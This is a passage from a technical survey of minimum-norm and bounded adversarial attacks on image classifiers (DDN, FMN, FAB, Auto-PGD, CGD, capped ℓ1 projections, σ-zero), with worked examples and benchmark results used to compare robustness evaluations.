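DeepFool compared better with DDN on ImageNet than its mean perturbation suggests. It succeeded on 98.5% of the images, and its median perturbation was 0.266, against 0.319 for 1,000 steps of DDN. DDN's rounding may account for some of this gap. An image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, and a rounded perturbation of size 0.319 can change at most about 6,600 of them, by one grey level each. An attack that does not round can spread a perturbation of the same size over every value.

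DDN also won the untargeted track of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and came third in the targeted track. Attackers in the challenge had no access to the weights of the models they attacked.

### Training with DDN

A hundred steps per image is cheap enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues ran DDN on each training image, shortened the result to a maximum ℓ2 size where necessary (2.4 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10), and updated the weights on the altered images only. PGD training uses the worst example within a bound, whereas this method uses the closest example that fools the model and so tries to push the decision boundary away from the image. They tested the models with the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and DDN, and counted an image as robust only if all three failed within the given ℓ2 size:

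| Training | MNIST, 1.5 | MNIST, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| PGD, by Mądry and colleagues | 67.3% | 38.6% | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| DDN | 87.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The DDN models were also slightly more accurate on clean images. But Mądry and colleagues had trained their models against ℓ∞ perturbations, while the table measures robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. The comparison shows that training against ℓ2 attacks improves robustness to them, but it gives little evidence on whether DDN is a better training attack than PGD with an ℓ2 bound.

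### The FMN algorithm

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues kept its moving bound and built an attack for all four norms, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). It starts with δ = 0 and ε = 0 and lowers the margin loss L. At step k it does the following:

1. Compute L and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Choose the new bound:
   - If no image has succeeded yet, set ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖g‖_q.
   - If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, multiply ε by 1 + γₖ.
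   - If the current image succeeds, save δ if it is the smallest so far. Then set ε to ε(1 − γₖ) or to the size of the best δ, whichever is smaller.
3. Rescale g to an ℓ2 length of αₖ and move δ against it.
4. If δ is larger than ε, project it onto the allowed set. Then clip the pixels.

At the end the attack returns the smallest success it has saved.

The first rule in line 2 is the distance formula for a linear model, with q the dual exponent of p. In the two-input model it gives the exact distance on the first step, whereas DDN needed about 20 steps to come down from 1. But in an exactly linear model, the attack reaches L = 0, which does not yet count as an error, and the formula then adds nothing more to the bound. If the margin of a real network flattens on the way to the boundary, the estimate can fall short repeatedly. DDN cannot stall like this, because it raises the bound by 5% after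 every failure.

Both the bound's step γ and the perturbation's step α shrink along a cosine curve:

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

Pintor and colleagues decreased γ from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001. The bound therefore changes by several percent or more per step early on, when the direction of δ is still poor, and by 0.01% at the end. In DDN the bound still changes by 5% at the last step.

FMN also uses the margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish. It can start from an image of another class instead of from x. In that case, it runs a ten-step binary search between the two images to find a point near the boundary, then uses the remaining steps to improve it.

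### Why rescaling fails outside ℓ2

DDN stretches or shrinks δ to length ε at every step, while FMN leaves δ unchanged unless it exceeds the bound. The difference matters most for the sparse norms, ℓ1 and ℓ0. Rescaling multiplies all entries by the same number, so in the two-input model δ stays proportional to the gradient, (3, 1), and first reaches the boundary at (0.36, 0.12). That point has the smallest possible ℓ2 norm, but its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are both 20% above their minimums.

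Projection can change the ratio between the entries of δ. Suppose the ℓ1 bound is 0.41 and the first step, of length 1, takes δ to (0.949, 0.316). The ℓ1 projection subtracts 0.539 from the first entry and sets the second to zero, which leaves (0.41, 0). There L is −0.03, so the model misclassifies the input. Rescaling cannot enforce an ℓ0 bound, because multiplying δ by a non-zero number does not change how many entries are non-zero.

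Stretching a small δ out to the bound also restricts the search. After the bound increases, FMN's perturbation can stay inside the larger set and move through it, but DDN rescales its perturbation to the edge, which enlarges entries that the current gradient may no longer increase.

FMN uses the same step direction for every norm, which makes the step size harder to choose for ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a step of ℓ2 length 1 changes a typical value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried starting step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

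### How FMN performed

Pintor and colleagues tested four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images each, with about 1,000 queries per run. They reported the median distortion and counted each failure as infinitely large. They also tuned every attack in two ways. One kept the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image, with different settings or starting points. The other used a single setting for the whole dataset, which is closer to ordinary use. For untargeted ℓ2 attacks the medians were:

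| Model | DDN, best per image | FMN, best per image | DDN, one setting | FMN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 1.71 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, DDN training | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, interval bounds | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training and extra data | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
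| CIFAR-10, DDN training | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In ℓ2, FMN performs about as well as DDN, except on the PGD-trained MNIST model, where it is much better, and on the model trained with interval bounds (a method that aims at provable robustness), where it is worse.

FMN improved most in the sparse norms, ℓ0 and ℓ1. Its main competitor there was the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards x. With the best settings for each image, FMN had the smallest median ℓ1 perturbation on all seven models, for example 3.04 against 3.75 on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model. With one setting for all images, both attacks did worse, but FMN's results worsened far less. On the PGD-trained MNIST model, the median ℓ1 perturbation rose from 2.95 to 4.18 for FMN and from 5.81 to 49.8 for the Brendel-Bethge attack. In ℓ0 on the same model, FMN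 went from 9 changed pixels to 33 and the Brendel-Bethge attack from 8 to 152.

Pintor and colleagues counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its result at 1,000 queries. In ℓ2, DDN needed 4 to 20 and FMN 7 to 28 on all but two models. The exceptions were the PGD-trained MNIST model, where DDN needed 136 and FMN 94, and the interval-bound model, where DDN needed 474 and FMN 190. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 33 to 799. An attack that gets stuck early does well on this measure, because it is compared with its own final result. On the PGD-trained MNIST model, the Carlini-Wagner attack's median perturbation was still 4.22 after 1,000 queries. DDN and FMN took about the same time per query, but FMN was a little slower because it may also compute the norm of the gradient.

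On ImageNet they compared FMN with PGD at fixed bounds, using 1,000 queries, two undefended networks and 1,000 images:

| Norm and bound | PGD, ResNet18 | FMN, ResNet18 | PGD, VGG16 | FMN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN won or tied in every comparison, although PGD was given the bounds in advance and FMN was not. The comparison is not entirely even, because PGD's step size came from a grid whose smallest value, 0.001, is 2.5 times the ℓ∞ bound. If PGD used its usual sign steps, every step would have left each pixel at one edge of the allowed interval or the other. The ℓ∞ bound is also only a tenth of a grey level, so an ordinary image file could not store these perturbations.

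### Robust models on which FMN lost

FMN did worse than other attacks mainly on two MNIST models, the PGD-trained one and the interval-bound one. On the interval-bound model, DDN found smaller ℓ2 perturbations than FMN in both kinds of tuning, and the gap was larger for targeted attacks, where the median was 1.33 for DDN and 1.85 for FMN. In ℓ∞, the Brendel-Bethge attack was slightly better than FMN on both models (0.330 against 0.339 and 0.402 against 0.404) and clearly better for targeted attacks on the PGD-trained model (0.355 against 0.389).

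Pintor and colleagues suspect that these models have noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean image, which make the attack's first steps unreliable. FMN's opening estimate looks especially vulnerable to this because it divides the margin by the gradient norm. A gradient a hundred times too small gives a bound a hundred times too large. The attack then first succeeds far from x, and later small cuts to the bound have to bring it back. Pintor and colleagues suggest averaging gradients over randomly altered copies of the input.

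An independent test found that FMN has a more serious problem on such models, where it often finds no adversarial example at all. Rony, Granger and colleagues ran the attacks on four MNIST models, three of them robust, in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020; a later version covers FMN). With 100 steps, the ℓ2 version of FMN succeeded on 71.0% of the images, averaged over the models, and DDN on 98.5%. With 1,000 steps, FMN succeeded on 96.0% and DDN on 99.8%. Medians tend to hide these failures because a median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. The two attacks performed almost equally on ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 models, and FMN was better on ImageNet, with a median perturbation norm of 0.36 against DDN's 0.50.

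The same paper casts doubt on the original reason for dropping the penalty weight. Its own attack, ALMA, brings the weight back but adjusts it at every step, raising it while the model still answers correctly and lowering it after a success. The adjustment has to be smooth. On one MNIST digit, the attack reached a final ℓ2 size of 1.71 with a running average of the weight and 2.13 without it. With 1,000 steps, ALMA succeeded on every image in all three datasets, and its median ℓ2 distortions of 1.61, 0.38 and 0.35 were no larger than those of either moving-bound attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack thus seems to have been slow because it repeatedly searched for a constant weight, rather than because it used a weight at all.

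### Following the boundary without a bound

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, look for the smallest perturbation without setting any bound. Their attack, known as FAB, extends DeepFool, which stops at the first success and has no reason to stay close to the original image. Each step of FAB works as follows:

1. For every wrong class, treat the difference between its score and the true class's score as linear around the current image. Pick the class whose linear boundary is nearest.
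2. Find the valid image on that boundary closest to the current image, and the valid image on it closest to the original x.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly past the boundary (by a factor of 1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10).
4. If the model errs, save the image if it is the closest success so far, and move 10% of the way back to x.

The weight on the point nearest to x pulls the search towards small perturbations. It equals the current image's distance to the linear estimate of the boundary, divided by the sum of that distance and x's distance to the same estimate. Croce and Hein cap the weight at 0.1 because the estimate is reliable only near the current image. After the last step, the attack interpolates three times between x and the closest adversarial example it found, to get closer to the boundary.

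In the two-input model, FAB's first step gives an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.398, which is 5% past the boundary. The 10% backward move shortens it to 0.359, and the second step gives 0.381. Interpolation then finds the exact minimum of 0.3795, since the model is linear. The backward move serves the same purpose as cutting the bound in DDN. FAB doesn't need to raise a bound after a failure, because its next step heads straight for the boundary.

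FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant does not change its result. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 90.2% accuracy against PGD on cross-entropy at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, because its scores were so large that the gradient vanished. After they divided the scores by a million, PGD lowered the accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step. FAB lowered it to 0.3% on the original network. FMN is also unaffected by such scaling when it works on raw scores, since it uses only the ratio of the margin to its gradient and the direction of the gradient. DDN rescales the cross-entropy gradient, but this cannot recover a gradient that has already rounded to zero.

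Rony and colleagues had measured 67.3% accuracy for the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, using three attacks combined. FAB with 100 restarts reduced this to 12.2%. At a size of 2.0, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.2%, while PGD with 100 restarts left 57.8%. On the same model in ℓ∞, FAB was weaker than PGD, leaving 81.3% accuracy at a bound of 0.325 where PGD left 64.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and FAB in ℓ1.

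One FAB run gives the accuracy at every bound, while PGD needs a new run for each. For five bounds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and FAB took 12,093. But each FAB step takes more computation than a step of DDN or FMN because it needs the gradient for every class. With ten classes, Rony and colleagues counted 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes for 100 steps of FAB in their 2020 comparison, against 100 of each for DDN and FMN. Computing every gradient becomes impractical with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so Croce and Hein instead target a few of the most likely wrong classes, one at a time.

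FMN's method of moving the bound has held up better than DDN's. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built a minimum-norm version of PGD that moves its bound as FMN does. They also used a program to choose the best combinations from a pool of attacks that included FMN and DDN. The program selected FMN for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but did not select DDN for ℓ2.

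## Faults of clipping at a fixed bound, and repairs: from 2020

Researchers have improved PGD by moving the bound, and also by keeping it fixed and changing the steps, the loss or the projection. In 2020 Croce and Hein started with the fixed step size, which can leave the attack jumping between the same few points for the rest of its run.

### Two points on the edge

The linear two-input model cannot show this, because its gradient never changes direction. A curved one can:

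L = 0.29 − δ₁ + 8(δ₂ − 0.15)².

Let the bound be ε = 0.3 and the step α = 0.1. The attacker lowers L with sign steps, so δ₁ always rises and δ₂ always moves towards 0.15.

| Step | δ | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.47 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.21 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.11 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.01 |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.01 |

From step 3 on, the clip cancels every move in δ₁, and δ₂ jumps back and forth over its best value. The attack fails with L = 0.01, although (0.3, 0.15) lies within the bound and gives L = −0.01. A step of 0.05 would get there from either point in the cycle. If the constant in L were 0.35 instead of 0.29, no perturbation within the bound would succeed, so the cycle would only waste computation.

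Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found such cycles in real networks, mostly on images that the model classifies correctly throughout the attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between the gradient signs of successive steps settled near 0.7. Between steps two apart it settled at 1, meaning the signs were identical, so the attack was alternating between two points. For vectors of +1s and −1s, the cosine is 1 minus twice the share of entries that differ, so 0.7 means that about 15% of the pixel values reversed direction at every step. The other 85% were pushed the same way each time and must have been at their limits, since they would otherwise have kept moving.

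Some cycles are more complex or start later. On the same model, one run entered a two-point cycle after 845 steps and another entered a four-point cycle after 934. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR images than on the larger ImageNet images.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, the improved PGD that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack, changes its own step size, and the user chooses only the number of steps, N. The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its interval to the other. Each step from the current point xₖ works as follows:

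1. Take a sign step of size η and clip, which gives a point z.
2. Move to xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) and clip again. The last term is momentum, which repeats a quarter of the previous move.
3. Save the new point if its loss is the highest so far.
4. At a checkpoint, halve η and return to the saved point if either of these conditions holds:
   - Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
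   - The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not risen since.

For N = 100, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the allowed set with large steps, and the shorter later stretches let it refine the best point. If the attack halves η at every checkpoint, the last step has size ε/128.

The conditions would detect the cycles of a fixed-step attack. Over a full cycle the loss returns to its starting value, so at least one step must fail to raise it. In a two-point cycle at most half of the steps raise the loss, which meets the first condition. In a four-point cycle three of the four steps could raise the loss, which is exactly 75%, so only the second condition would detect the cycle.

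Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a model's scores are very large. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

DLR = −(true class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the picture of a cat with scores 2.0, 0.8 and −1.0, DLR is −1.2/3.0 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves DLR at −0.4, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.30 to about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

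To measure the gain, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using 100 steps and five restarts. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step of ε/4 was most often the best of the six.

| Loss | Mean robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Mean robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
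|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The adaptive step lowered average accuracy under attack by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and replacing cross-entropy with DLR in Auto-PGD lowered it by 5.5. About half of the 5.5-point drop came from two models whose cross-entropy gradients were almost useless. One of them kept 85.6% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but less than 1% with DLR or the plain margin loss. DLR was weaker than the margin loss on some models, but never by more than 5 points, while the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR on others.

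When PGD with a fixed step clearly beat Auto-PGD, the best step was usually 2ε. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with that step and cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 57.3%, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 62.0%. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences in such models make the gradient less reliable, so that jumping across the allowed set works better as a kind of informed random search. On most other models, 2ε was the worst of the three steps.

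### Stopping when a point comes back

Doldo and colleagues kept the step size fixed and used the cycles to save computation. In PGD without momentum, the next point depends only on the current point and the gradient there. If the attack returns to a point, it must therefore repeat the moves it made after its first visit. It has already checked every point in that loop without success, so it can stop and report the same result as a full run. This holds only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. It also fails for attacks with momentum, because their next point depends on the previous move as well.

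Their algorithm starts from the unaltered image and stops with a success as soon as the model makes a mistake. Otherwise, it compares the new perturbation with all the earlier ones and stops with a failure if it finds a match. For these comparisons it stores a short number for each perturbation, its dot product with a fixed random vector. Two different perturbations could in principle give the same number and end an attack too early.

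That had no visible effect in the tests, which covered twelve models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. With a step of ε/4 and at most 1,000 steps, the robust accuracy was the same to two decimal places with and without cycle detection on all twelve. The savings varied widely:

- **ImageNet:** about 90% fewer steps on four models and 42% on the fifth.
- **CIFAR-100:** 96% fewer on two models and less than 2% on the other two.
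- **CIFAR-10:** 95% and 96% fewer on two models and 46% on the third.

On the two models where the method saved almost nothing, the extra bookkeeping made the attack 0.3% and 1.9% slower. The comparison is otherwise strict, because the ordinary PGD runs also stopped at the first success. According to Doldo and colleagues, three widely used attack libraries keep running after the first success, so their users would save more. The images that fooled a model did so after a median of two or three steps.

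On eight of the twelve models, PGD began to repeat itself after an average of only 35 to 98 steps on images that withstood the attack. For most of these images, running it for 1,000 steps adds computation without making the attack stronger. Where cycles were rare, the extra steps helped only slightly. Doubling the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points on the two CIFAR-100 models with the smallest savings.

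### Does the adaptive step help?

Doldo and colleagues then compared their attack with Auto-PGD on the seven CIFAR models and concluded that a fixed step is often the stronger choice. Both attacks used cross-entropy and at most 500 steps per image, which Auto-PGD divided into five runs of 100. The names are those in RobustBench:

| Model | Robust accuracy, fixed step | Robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
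|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 45.02% | 56.48% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.46% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 48.41% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.30% | 51.01% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 62.02% | 69.35% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 70.09% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 58.38% |

The fixed step left lower accuracy on five models, and on four of them by 7 to 11 points. Croce and Hein had already attacked one of those four, the Carmon2019 model, with the same loss, bound and number of steps. They measured 61.86% accuracy with a fixed step of ε/4, which agrees with the table. With Auto-PGD they measured 61.47%, almost 8 points below the table's figure, and even a single run of 100 steps gave 61.74%. The Auto-PGD run by Doldo and colleagues therefore seems to have gone wrong on this model, although they used the published program. The other three large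 gaps look similar and may have the same cause, but there is no second measurement to check them against.

Auto-PGD did better on two of the remaining three models, by 0.5 and 1.2 points, and worse on the third, by 0.2. These gaps fit the averages of Croce and Hein, so the two sets of results are mostly consistent if the doubtful runs are excluded. On ordinary robust models, the adaptive step lowers the measured accuracy by about a point or less. A fixed step size with cycle detection comes close to that with much less computation. On these three models, it used 12 to 14 times fewer steps than Auto-PGD on the images that withstood the attack.

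Doldo and colleagues also object that the original comparison treated PGD unfairly, since a run stuck in a cycle could have used its remaining steps from a new random start. In their tests, restarting such runs lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. They recommend running the fast attack first and slower ones only on the images that remain. The slower attacks still matter because the fixed step came within 1 point of RobustBench's published robust accuracy on all but one ImageNet model, but only within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

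### Recording the whole path

Detecting a cycle requires recording the attack step by step. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether such records can also show how robust a model is. Using one small network architecture on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, Durgule compared ordinary training with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD from one random start and recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the model first misclassified the image.

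Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones, because the two robust models had nearly the same loss curves, with final losses 0.052 apart, but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and those accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two models' robust accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%.

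The study also finds that the time of failure separates the models best. This is almost true by definition, because the share of images that survive all 20 steps is the robust accuracy on the images tested, apart from the effect of restarts. The difference in gradients is more informative. At the first step, the cosine similarity averaged 0.76 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, yet the second model was at least as robust at both bounds. So, at least for this network, a large change in the attack's direction between steps is not by itself a sign of a weak model.

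### A separate step size for each entry

Auto-PGD has one step size for the whole image. Tao and colleagues proposed a separate one for each pixel value. They observed that the sign step already scales each entry separately. The sign of a gradient entry gᵢ equals gᵢ/√(gᵢ²), so PGD takes an ordinary gradient step and divides each entry by its own current size. Dividing instead by an average over all past steps, and shrinking the step in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the steps, gives AdaGrad, a method for training neural networks.

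Suppose the gradient of one pixel is 1 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. PGD moves the pixel up by α and then down by α, back to where it started, although the second gradient is a tenth the size of the first. AdaGrad moves it up by α and then down by

α · 0.1 / (√2 · √((1² + 0.1²)/2)) ≈ 0.1α.

A pixel that swings back and forth therefore settles. Tao and colleagues combined the idea with momentum in an attack called AdaMI, which divides the momentum by a running average of its past size.

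They proved that the loss at the average of AdaMI's points approaches the maximum when the loss is a concave function of the input, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. Plain sign steps have no such guarantee. In the curved two-input example, −L is concave, but PGD cycles without reaching its maximum. The loss of a deep network is not concave in general, and Tao and colleagues' only reason for assuming that it is concave is that the allowed set is small. The proof also applies to the average of the points, whereas the attack returns the last one.

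Tao and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-34, an undefended ImageNet network, with ε = 8/255 and ten steps, and mainly measured whether they fooled other networks. On ResNet-34 itself, PGD already succeeded on 98.7% of the images and AdaGrad on 99.8%, which leaves almost no room to compare them. On seven other networks, AdaGrad improved on the basic iterative method by 3.5 points for one and by less than a point for the rest. AdaMI gained 0.4 to 4.3 points over the same attack with plain momentum and sign steps, but its images differed more from the originals on a standard measure of image quality. These results support a small benefit for attacks on unseen models, but the experiments did not test whether per-entry steps find a higher loss than Auto-PGD on a robust model, where cycling matters.

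### Putting the bound into the loss

The repairs described so far change the step and keep the clip. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) criticises the clip itself. The loss does not include the bound, so its gradient can keep pointing outside the allowed set even when a successful perturbation inside the set lies in another direction. The paper's attack, CGD, lets the perturbation leave the allowed set but penalises it for doing so, much as Carlini and Wagner penalised changes above a threshold in 2016.

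The overrun of a pixel value is the distance by which it lies outside its allowed interval. CGD minimises

w · (classification loss) + (1 − w) · (sum of the squared overruns),

where w is a weight. The square makes the push back to the interval grow with the distance. A pixel that is 0.02 too high gets a slope of 0.04 from the penalty, and one that is 0.2 too high gets 0.4.

CGD is mainly a targeted attack, and its classification loss sums the amounts by which other classes outscore the target. If the target class scores 1.0 and two others score 1.3 and 1.2, the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and its gradient lowers both of the higher scores. The usual margin loss acts only on the higher of the two, so they can keep alternating in the lead. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, Lin and colleagues found that for 226 of 512 images, Auto-PGD with the margin loss returned to the same prediction at least ten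 times at some bound.

The attack runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image, with w = 0.1 and a tolerance for overruns of between 1.5ε and 8ε, depending on the model.
2. Take one sign step of size ε and clip.
3. From then on, take steps with Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner had used, and do not clip.
4. Halve w at every step where some pixel's overrun exceeds the tolerance.
5. Halve the tolerance every 15 steps.
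6. After each step, make a copy of the image, round it to 256 levels, clip it to the bound and test it. Return the copy if the model gives the target class.

The clip therefore still applies, but to the copy that the model must misclassify, while the search continues from the unclipped point. The shrinking tolerance keeps the two close together. At ε = 16/255, a tolerance that starts at 1.5ε falls below half a grey level after six halvings.

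Lin and colleagues compared 100-step attacks on seven robust CIFAR-10 models and two robust ImageNet models. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, CGD found on average 1.2% to 5.1% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the best of three older losses. On ImageNet it found 11.0% more at ε = 4/255 and 13.6% more at 8/255. These percentages are relative to Auto-PGD's count, so if Auto-PGD fools a model on 4,000 images, 1% more means 40 more images.

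Most of the gain comes from the new classification loss. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD was 0.6% to 4.5% better with that loss than with the older ones, and CGD added only 0.3% to 1.3% on average. Even this smaller gain does not isolate the effect of clipping, because CGD also uses the size of the gradient instead of its sign, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting tolerance for each model, while Auto-PGD needs no tuning. The gain over Auto-PGD with the same loss was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of model and bound. CGD took 11% to 19% less time, for example 22 seconds instead of about 27 for 512 images on one CIFAR-10 model. An untargeted version, which uses the margin loss, beat Auto-PGD in 28 of 35 tests at ε = 4/255 and in all 35 at 16/255.

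A small gain is plausible for ℓ∞, because clipping treats each pixel separately and, when the loss is linear, leads to the best corner of the allowed set. The clipped path can be worse only if the loss is curved.

### The ℓ1 ball and the pixel limits

In ℓ1, the projection changes many pixels at once, and mistakes in it do more harm. The exact projection of Croce and Hein takes the pixel limits into account. These limits also change the best step. Without them, the best step would alter a single entry, but an entry at 0.5 can change by only 0.5. For a linear loss, the best perturbation therefore pushes the entry with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, and so on until the total change reaches the bound. With the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 12 and entries that can change by 0.5 on average, this takes about 24 entries.

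Croce and Hein studied this expected number and built an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD around the exact projection. The attack is strong even with few steps, and its results showed that the ℓ1 robustness reported in earlier papers was too high. Adversarial training with this attack produced the most ℓ1-robust classifier at the time.

An ℓ1 attack can still concentrate its change on a few pixels and alter them drastically. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 bound and added a cap c on the change to any one entry. The exact projection changes only in that each entry's limit becomes the smaller of c and the distance to its pixel limit. The attack finds θ, the common amount to subtract, by bisection.

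Take three pixels at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, an unconstrained change of (0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and an ℓ1 bound of 0.3:

| Method | θ | Resulting δ | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection, no cap | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.2, 0) | 0.3 |
| Then clip to c = 0.15 | – | (0.1, 0.15, 0) | 0.25 |
| Exact projection with c = 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.1, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.3 |

Clipping afterwards leaves part of the bound unused, whereas the joint projection moves that part to other pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ1 bound of 4 and a cap of 16/255, the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.2% of the images with the cap inside the loop and on 46.7% with clipping afterwards. For FMN the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN's success rate falls further because its perturbation ends just past the decision boundary, so even a small reduction can make the attack fail.

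Shirian and colleagues ran these two attacks and SLIDE, an older ℓ1 version of PGD, on six undefended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations of attack and model, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. At the tightest such cap, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any entry fell by 80%. The SLIDE comparison mixes the effects of the cap and the projection, because the uncapped runs used SLIDE's original projection and the capped runs used the exact one.

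The capped attacks spread their perturbations over more entries, as well as making them smaller. On an ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped Auto-PGD at the ℓ1 size that each capped perturbation had reached. The median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. They also measured how many entries effectively share the change, using ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which is 10 when ten entries change equally. Its median was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it.

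Some capped attacks even succeeded more often than the uncapped ones. Auto-PGD fooled ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack fell at least 15 points short of the success rate possible within its bound. On another ImageNet network, taking the best of five runs raised the uncapped success rate from 88.7% to 92.4% and narrowed the gap to a capped attack from 4 points to 2. Even with the exact projection and an adaptive step, a 100-step attack in the ℓ1 ball can fall well short of the worst case.

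Results varied among adversarially trained models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 attacks, Auto-PGD kept 97% of its success under a cap of 32/255. On two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced Auto-PGD's success by more than 5%. One possible reason is that ℓ∞ training makes a model robust to small changes to every pixel, so an ℓ1 attack on it has to rely on large changes to a few.

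## Moving bounds for sparse changes and for unseen models: from 2021

An ℓ0 attack is the extreme case of a concentrated perturbation. FMN handles this norm with a moving bound on the number of changed entries. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) is an attack for ℓ0 alone. It sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero and adjusts τ during the attack, without bounding the number of changed entries.

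### A count that gradient descent can lower

A count has no useful gradient, so σ-zero replaces it with a smooth sum:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An entry with no change adds 0 and an entry with a large change adds almost 1. The slope says how strongly gradient descent pushes an entry back towards zero:

| Change δᵢ | Counts as | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.7 |
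| 0.03 | 0.474 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |

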